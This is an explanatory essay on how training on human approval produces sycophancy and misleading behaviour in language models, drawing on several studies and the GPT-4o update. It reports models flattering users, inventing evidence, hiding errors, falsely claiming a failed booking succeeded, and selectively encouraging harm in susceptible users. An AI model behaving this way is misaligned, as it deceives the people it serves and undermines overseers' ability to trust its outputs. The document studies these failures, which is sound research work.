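change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

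Cov is the covariance under the starting policy, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the starting policy, the same normaliser as in the formula for the optimum. (The paper uses β for optimisation pressure, so its β is the inverse of the one here.)

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and divides by Z. The new share of agreement is therefore the average of A × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of A, gives the formula.

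It can be checked on the earlier example, in which a user asks about a faulty calculation. The plain correct answer has a starting probability of 50% and a reward of 0, the detailed correct answer has 30% and 0.5, and the flattering wrong answer has 20% and 1. At β = 1:

- Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.649 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.538.
- The average of A × e^r is 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, because only the flattering answer agrees.
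- The covariance is 0.544 − 0.2 × 1.538 = 0.236.
- The change is 0.236 / 1.538 = 0.153.

The flattering answer's share therefore rises from 20% to 35%, as the direct calculation also gave.

When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately Cov(A, r)/β, which uses the reward itself instead of its exponential. In the example, this is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.13 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.153. The approximation fails when the penalty is weak: at β = 0.1 it predicts a rise of 1.3, although a share can't exceed 1.

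Because A can only be 0 or 1, the formula can also be written as

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreement, M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from the effect. That holds for moderate pressure, but strong pressure can overcome it. The table shows how often the policy gives the flattering answer if it starts at 20%, as before, or at only 1%, with the two correct answers in the same proportion to each other.

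| Starting share of the flattering answer | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 80% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 14% | 80% |

The direction can also reverse as pressure increases, because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user and all score 1. The other half correct the user; 90% of these score 0, and the other 10% are superb and score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 its share rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 1 its share is 48%, and at β = 0.5 it is 15%, because the superb corrections dominate. If a few flattering answers had the extreme scores instead, stronger pressure would favour flattery even where corrections scored higher on average. A test at one level of optimisation may therefore be misleading about another.

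Best-of-N has a similar formula, in which agreement changes by N × Cov(A, u^(N−1)) and u is again the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one.

### How raters' choices favour agreement

The reward gap between agreement and correction has to come from the comparisons. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward of agreeing answers then exceeds that of correcting answers by

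B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

A mixed pair contains one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing one. If raters pick it 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Comparing two agreeing answers helps the reward model rank such answers, but only mixed pairs show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

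Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still have the lower average reward, because B averages log-odds, and a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a typical correction 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd flattery and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but

B = 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

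Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. But at β = 1, the absurd answers almost disappear and the plausible ones become more common. If half of the starting answers agreed, 57% would agree after training. The average gap in reward predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is very weak, so a developer should also compare the scores of plausible flattery with those of good corrections.

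If raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, B can mislead even about the average reward. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward is 0.07 lower for agreement than for correction. They also prove that this cannot happen when B is large compared with the reward model's typical error on mixed pairs.

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake because they share the mistake and think the correction is wrong. Even if they don't share it, they may find agreement kinder or more supportive. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the first cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and they conjecture that hiring separate raters would reduce sycophancy. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, fits this. But the three datasets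 also differ in their users, their prompts and the models being compared, so the conjecture still needs a direct test. Separate raters would not solve the problem completely, since the crowdworkers who judged the 266 misconceptions had not written the prompts and some were still persuaded by false answers.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from quizzes and knowledge tests. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given.

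For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. This rate was similar across the three reward models despite their different sizes. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

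The researchers then split the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had. They took a different language model, trained only by imitation, and picked the best of N of its ordinary answers. As N grew, the model agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second, as the theory predicts. After further training with PPO, the model was also more sycophantic overall than before, even though correction had scored higher on most prompts.

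This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is in leading assistants, whose developers often use much larger, private reward models. The two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. An instruction to support the user tends to produce encouraging text, and the reward models may have been scoring the encouragement or the length, which the study did not control for.

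### A penalty for agreeing

Their proposed remedy subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = β ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if M₁ is not larger than M₀. In the example at β = 0.25, λ is 0.69, which lowers the flattering answer's reward from 1 to about 0.31.

| | Plain correct | Detailed correct | Flattering wrong |
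|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 with the penalty | 15% | 65% | 20% |

The penalty doesn't change the scores of the two correct answers, so training still shifts the policy from the plain one to the detailed one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more than the starting policy, the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the unpenalised optimum, which makes the penalty the smallest correction in that sense.

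The method only stops training from adding sycophancy, so a model that starts out agreeing with 20% of false claims still agrees with 20% of them afterwards. A larger penalty could lower the rate, but it would move the model further from the unpenalised optimum. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is also impractical, so a developer would probably use a single value, which would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

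The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably during training. The detector has to identify both that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it, and either can be hard. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one by leaving out the objections. If the detector catches only open agreement, training may teach the policy to endorse false claims in vaguer language. If it mistakes true claims for false ones, training will discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

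### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

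In its first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its fuller account, published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

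The covariance formula shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose correction scores 0.5 higher than agreement on the main reward, on average, but 1 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, correction stays ahead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If it makes up half, agreement leads by 0.25. Agreement earns more reward once the weight on thumbs passes one third. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

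OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' positive reaction. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". A test based on users' approval was unlikely to catch the problem, because it had the same bias as the new reward signal. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the test scores look good.

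The episode is limited evidence about RLHF. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Thumbs ratings also differ from the paired comparisons of the classic pipeline, because users rate one answer to their own question without seeing an alternative. But OpenAI knew the training in detail and had little reason to invent a cause that reflected badly on it. The episode also shows that a deployed model can become sycophantic within one round of post-training and that users' short-term approval can fail to reveal it.

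### What users prefer, and what it does to them

Most research on sycophancy tests whether a model agrees with false statements of fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, where a model can flatter users by approving of what they did. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average.

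One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, so the human rate of affirming the writer's actions is zero by construction. The models affirmed those actions in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time. All these rates leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly disapproved.

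Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to validate them or to disapprove of their actions. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the validating version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants read a short exchange and imagined being someone whom a community had judged to be in the wrong. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person in the conflict after a disapproving answer and in 50% after a validating one.

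In the live chats, participants nevertheless rated the validating answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They also trusted the validating chatbot more, and often called its answers "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

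These ratings matter for training because users gave them at the point when a developer would collect feedback. A reward fitted to them would probably favour the answers that made people less willing to apologise. However, each participant saw only one kind of answer, so the ratings do not directly measure the bias on mixed pairs. Raters who compare a validating answer with a disapproving one may choose differently.

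The study also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, which also shows how hard it would be to build a detector for the agreement penalty. In the live chats, nobody knew whether the participants had been in the wrong, so some may have been correct to feel more in the right. The experiments in which a community had already judged the person to be at fault are better evidence that validation distorts judgement. The survey of 11 models does not show that RLHF made them sycophantic, because it did not compare them with their base models.

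### Instruction-tuned models that resisted

However, one direct comparison between base and instruction-tuned models suggests that post-training can protect against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to be consistent with itself, usually on its own outputs. For example, a model may answer a question several times and then train on the answer it gave the highest probability. Such methods need no human labels, but they could make an already sycophantic model more sycophantic.

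The researchers first made their models sycophantic by training them on about 20 conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The models learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. After consistency training, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with wrong answers more often, by 19.8 percentage points on average over five methods. In the instruction-tuned version, the rate fell by 0.2 points. The protection from instruction tuning was specific to sycophancy. When the researchers ran the experiment on models they had trained to hack rewards, both versions had roughly the same reduction, of about 15 points.

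Africa and Mani attribute the protection to RLHF. The experiment supports only the broader conclusion that something in Llama's post-training provided it, because the instruction-tuned version had been through all of that training, including imitation of good answers. The experiment also tested only whether models trained to be sycophantic became more so on one kind of arithmetic problem. A model that resists that increase can still flatter users about their essays or quarrels.

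The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training always makes models more prone to flattery. It fits the covariance formula, under which training can reduce agreement wherever corrections earn more reward, as they did on most prompts in the tests of public reward models. If post-training rewarded enough good corrections, a model could develop a tendency to correct users that later training does not easily remove.

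In another part of the same study, selecting answers by reward still increased sycophancy. The researchers sampled several answers and used a separate public reward model to choose which ones to train their sycophantic models on. When they instead trained the models on one unselected answer to each prompt, sycophancy hardly changed, falling by 0.7 points.

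## Whether models learn to convince raters instead of being right

Flattery wins approval from raters who share the user's mistake or enjoy agreement. Other raters may still approve a wrong answer because they lack the time or knowledge to check it. For example, a long program that doesn't work can look as good to them as one that does. Both programs then get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the working one. Training favours whatever makes a program or an argument look better, including some changes that also hide mistakes.

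### What approval rewards when nobody can check

Suppose half of a model's answers to hard questions are right, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if raters find it convincing and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each convincing answer by e², or about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives invented figures for two kinds of question. On one kind, 30% of both right and wrong answers are convincing before training. On the other, 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are.

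| | Answers that are right | Answers raters approve | Share of wrong answers raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally convincing, before training | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Equally convincing, after training | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| Right answers more convincing, before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Right answers more convincing, after training | 61% | 76% | 65% |

Training raises approval without changing accuracy if correct and wrong answers are equally easy to make convincing. If correct answers are easier to defend, accuracy also improves, but raters still approve a much larger share of the remaining mistakes than they did before training. The share of mistakes that raters approve can therefore rise even as the model becomes more accurate, so an experiment has to measure accuracy too.

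### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the case where raters see only part of what an assistant did. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to search the web usually reads the answer but not the pages behind it. The researchers expected this to become normal as assistants did more of their work through software tools, out of the user's sight.

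In their model, the assistant's work has a true value, but the rater sees only a record of it. The rater considers what might have produced that record, and how likely each possibility is, then judges the record by the average value of those possibilities. Choices between records follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward then matches the apparent value of the work, which can differ from the true value in two ways:

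apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues compare the policy with the highest apparent value, which RLHF aims at, with the policy that has the highest true value. They define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation means that the RLHF policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and that raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification means that the RLHF policy has a lower true value than the truly best policy and that raters underestimate it less. The assistant has spent effort on looking good at the expense of the task.

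They prove that if neither policy is best by the other's standard, the RLHF policy must show at least one of these failures. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for it than for the other policy. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

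Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both failures in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping dirt under the sofa, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice it while they are trying to watch television.

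A numerical example, adapted from one in the paper, shows how the same job can produce either kind of failure. An assistant has finished one task and may attempt a second, which has an even chance of success. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The usual brief report mentions only failures, so if it doesn't mention the second task, the assistant either succeeded or never tried. A detailed report would also show a success, but reading about it reduces the value to the rater by 1. When the brief report doesn't mention the second task, a trusting rater believes there is a 90% chance that the assistant succeeded, and a sceptical rater believes there is a 10% chance.

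| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value to a trusting rater | Apparent value to a sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the task | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts it, with a brief report | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Attempts it, with a detailed report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The sceptical rater's feedback teaches the assistant to write the tedious report. Once the rater's trust in silence passes 30%, the feedback instead teaches it to skip the task, which has no value but looks better than any honest attempt. The best choice, an attempt with a brief report, does not earn the highest reward at any level of trust.

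In another of the paper's examples, the assistant can suppress error messages. If a failure makes the outcome 5 points worse for the user and hiding it makes it 1 point worse still, hiding it earns a better rating unless a rater who sees no message about the job is at least 83% sure that something went wrong. A very suspicious rater can also do harm by marking down an assistant that sensibly didn't attempt a hopeless job, because the lack of a message looks like a hidden failure.

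Emmons told Filan that the definition of "deceptive" deliberately leaves out the system's internal reasoning, so it covers a policy that learned misleading behaviour by trial and error. Filan suggested that overjustification is sometimes welcome, because a developer worried about hidden mistakes might want an assistant that reports more than it needs to.

The theorem compares ideal policies, so it doesn't show how often or how badly real training fails. It also holds the rater's beliefs fixed while the policy changes. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average. Real raters probably fall between these two cases, since people who keep finding that silence meant "never tried" will eventually trust it less.

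A learning algorithm could also account for what raters did not see. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best policy in three. But the algorithm needed information about how raters interpret each record, and sometimes even that is not enough. If a success leaves the same record whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, no amount of feedback can show which behaviour the rater would prefer.

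### Testing approval against accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether a standard RLHF pipeline would produce misleading answers that nobody had intended, which they call "U-Sophistry". They chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could compare human approval with accuracy.

The reading task used questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other on general preferences from Arena.

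In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to difficult problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. The researchers lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This stand-in was crude, but its correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

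The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. All had passed a practice round that screened out careless and inaccurate judges. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

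| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three experiments, but the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time.

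The judges put in at least as much effort when evaluating the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Yet most individual judges, including nine of the ten programmers, made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model.

Their comments suggest that training made the reading model's arguments consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. The original model invented evidence too, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model supported a false claim about the finances of open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled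 code with fewer helper functions, which made judges more likely to rely on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clearer layout let the judge find the error.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the algorithm, caused most of the effect.

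### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models in the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, they could not tell a true argument from a plausible false one, which puts them in the "equally convincing" rows of the earlier table.

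The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens during reinforcement learning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough to settle the question. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and it could earn more reward only by arguing better for its guess. When they repeated the original training, each of their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model from the published code already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

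They then corrected the experiment with the general reward model by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 cannot process such long texts, so they used a newer policy, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before choosing and gave the reward model new instructions. With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

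To find out which change mattered, they kept the new policy and instructions but withheld the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose, which had happened in the original setup. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed that effect, but no run tested them separately. The new instructions also described a system that labels each quotation by whether it matches the story word for word, which makes invented evidence much easier to spot and which few human raters have.

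Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They said they had built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still regard it as unintended that the models misled human judges. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short and that many companies cannot afford to avoid this. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

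The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it doesn't show that the pipeline was standard. A reward model without the story can't catch false arguments by checking them against the text, which even a hurried rater can sometimes do. Hiding most of the story from the policy doesn't imitate any weakness of raters. The paper had mentioned neither choice, so readers could not have known how strongly the setup favoured persuasion over accuracy.

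Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and reran only one of the three original experiments. They did not repeat the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, though the same faults affected it. In the programming experiment, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has tested how much of the programming result this explains.

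They did not repeat the human study either. The original measurements still show that the models misled the people who judged them. The repaired model was right 72% of the time, but nobody knows whether its mistakes had become more convincing. In the invented figures above, false approvals more than tripled even though accuracy rose.

### When the model has the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot had a complete table of the products' features, which the customer could not see, so unlike a policy that is forced to guess, it could always have told the truth. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to supply the feedback.

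The researchers measured the true value of each conversation by its outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and scored less if the customer paid more than necessary. When the feedback came straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily through training, but the true value fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the televisions had this resolution, when none did.

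When the simulated customers instead learned how their purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together. This effect of timing strongly supports the argument that raters reward appearances when they cannot yet see results. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback also did worse than before on TruthfulQA, the test on which InstructGPT had improved so much, although its training had involved only shopping.

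The weakness is that simulated customers gave all the feedback used in training. Their only source of information was the chatbot, whereas a real customer could look up a television's resolution. In a later evaluation with real people, those advised by the model trained on feedback given after the outcome made better choices and were more satisfied.

### Hired annotators and ordinary users

So far, "rater" has covered both annotators, whom developers pay to compare answers, and users, who react to a chatbot they are using, but the incentives differ. An annotator follows written guidelines, usually compares two answers to someone else's question, and tells the model nothing about themselves. A user reacts to a single answer, often about their own life, after telling the model a good deal about themselves.

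*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its chatbot would leave a heart on a message. Meta then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction a different weight in each version. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts became 9.7% more common with a small weight and 28% more common with a larger one. Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so even the larger increase would bring the rate to about 1.3 in a thousand.

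Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, while safety scores fell by about the same amount at both weights. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and under strong optimisation it began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation. Han and colleagues accept that the reward model mainly captures a positive tone. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely put a heart on those. The study did not test whether the chatbot became less truthful, but a reward for hearts would not prevent that. Hearts resemble the thumbs ratings that OpenAI partly blamed for the GPT-4o update.

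A model trained on users' reactions could also learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training and seldom behaved badly. Within a few rounds, it learned different harmful behaviours in different settings:

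- As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through. The user could not see the error, as in Lang and colleagues' model.
- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the user's views.

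In these experiments, every user would reward such behaviour. The researchers then made some but not all users susceptible in the therapy conversations, and gave the model a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not directly say that these users were gullible.

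The formula for the optimal policy explains why the size of the group matters so little. Suppose a model initially gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. Susceptible users score it 1, other users score it −1, and everyone scores the proper reply 0. At β = 0.25, harmful replies to susceptible users rise to 36%, while those to other users almost disappear. The optimal policy is calculated separately for each prompt, so these figures would be the same whether susceptible users made up 2% of the population or half of it. With 2%, the overall rate of harmful replies falls from 1% to 0.7%, so a developer who watched only the average would see an improvement. In real training all users share the same network weights, but the experiment suggests that this doesn't prevent the model from learning to treat the two groups differently.

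If the model's input doesn't show who will judge its answer, the average reward determines what it learns. In this example, that average is −0.96 for the harmful reply, so the model learns to avoid that reply with everyone. This is Williams and colleagues' main reason for thinking that annotators are harder to exploit than users. A model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, such as inventing statistics. It can also adapt to individual annotators when they hold the conversations themselves, as crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF.

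Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models, and none when only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the examples, although it did improve scores on those tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But once the booking assistant no longer gained from lying about a booking, it learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

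The study used simulated users, since repeatedly deploying such a model to real ones would be expensive and possibly unethical. Its designers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users give such feedback. It doesn't show how many real users would, though the result for 2% suggests that a small share might be enough to affect the model's behaviour.

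### What counts as established

Training on approval can make a model more misleading when raters cannot see or check what matters. Lang and colleagues proved that an incentive to mislead exists in an idealised case, and the models in Wen and colleagues' study misled real people. No experiment has yet shown that RLHF has this effect when the annotators, the reward model and the policy all have the material needed to judge an answer. The accuracy results from the one repaired experiment suggest the opposite. Settling the question would require showing timed judges that experiment's answers from before and after training, and counting how many wrong answers they approve.

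The case against using users' reactions as a reward is stronger, because it includes two commercial systems, GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot, in which real users' approval conflicted with other measures of quality. The selective treatment of susceptible users, however, has so far appeared only in simulations. Micah Carroll, who helped lead the study of susceptible users, was also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment. He and his fellow critics accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the reading and programming experiments show how far ordinary training with annotators leads models to do so.

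## Whether the trained model itself aims at reward

Training on approval can produce a model that flatters, bluffs or hides its mistakes, but the behaviour doesn't show why the model does it. Reinforcement learning, by design, selects for behaviour that scores well. It is a separate claim that the resulting model is reward-seeking, meaning that it aims to score well and chooses its answers partly by predicting what will earn reward.

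As with the moon-landing answers, a reward-seeking model and one that has acquired a well-rewarded habit can behave identically in training. Their behaviour would differ if both learned that the reward model now scored blunt corrections higher than praise. The reward-seeking model would switch to blunt corrections at once, while a model with a habit of praising would keep praising until further training changed the habit.

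### Where reward enters an update

The simplest reinforcement learning method for a language model, the basic policy gradient, samples an answer y and then changes the network's weights:

change in weights = step size × (r(y) − b) × gradient of ln π(y)

Here r(y) is the answer's reward and b is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of y fastest. PPO limits the size of each change but uses the reward in the same way.

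In the earlier example of the faulty calculation, suppose the network has just one weight for each of the three answers, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its weight. The policy gives the flattering answer, which has a probability of 20%. The reward model scores it 1 and the average score is 0.35, so the multiplier is 0.65. The gradient is +0.8 for the flattering answer's weight, −0.5 for the plain answer's and −0.3 for the detailed answer's. With a step size of 1, the weights change by +0.52, −0.325 and −0.195, and the flattering answer's probability rises to 36%. If the reward model had scored the answer 0 instead, with the same average, the multiplier would have been −0.35 and the probability would have fallen to 14%.

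The reward appears in this calculation only as part of a multiplier, which the training software applies to a gradient that depends on the answer and the current weights. The policy can improve without receiving the score as input or having any information about how its answers are scored.

In a network with billions of weights, many computations contribute to each answer. When an answer scores highly, the training update strengthens the computations that made it more likely. A high score for a flattering answer could therefore strengthen a habit of agreeing or strengthen reasoning about what a grader would like, depending on which produced the answer.

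### Turner's argument and the replies

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against assuming that systems trained by reinforcement learning would pursue reward. In his view, reward shapes a system's habits and does not specify a goal. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish then, so the button strengthens computations that find and move rubbish. If the robot later discovers that the button changes its weights, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened an interest in it. The robot even has a reason not to, since pressing the button for its own sake would eventually turn it into a robot that no longer tidied up.

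Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that this does not show that the trained model wants high reward. By the same reasoning, people would mainly aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected for that, yet few do. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

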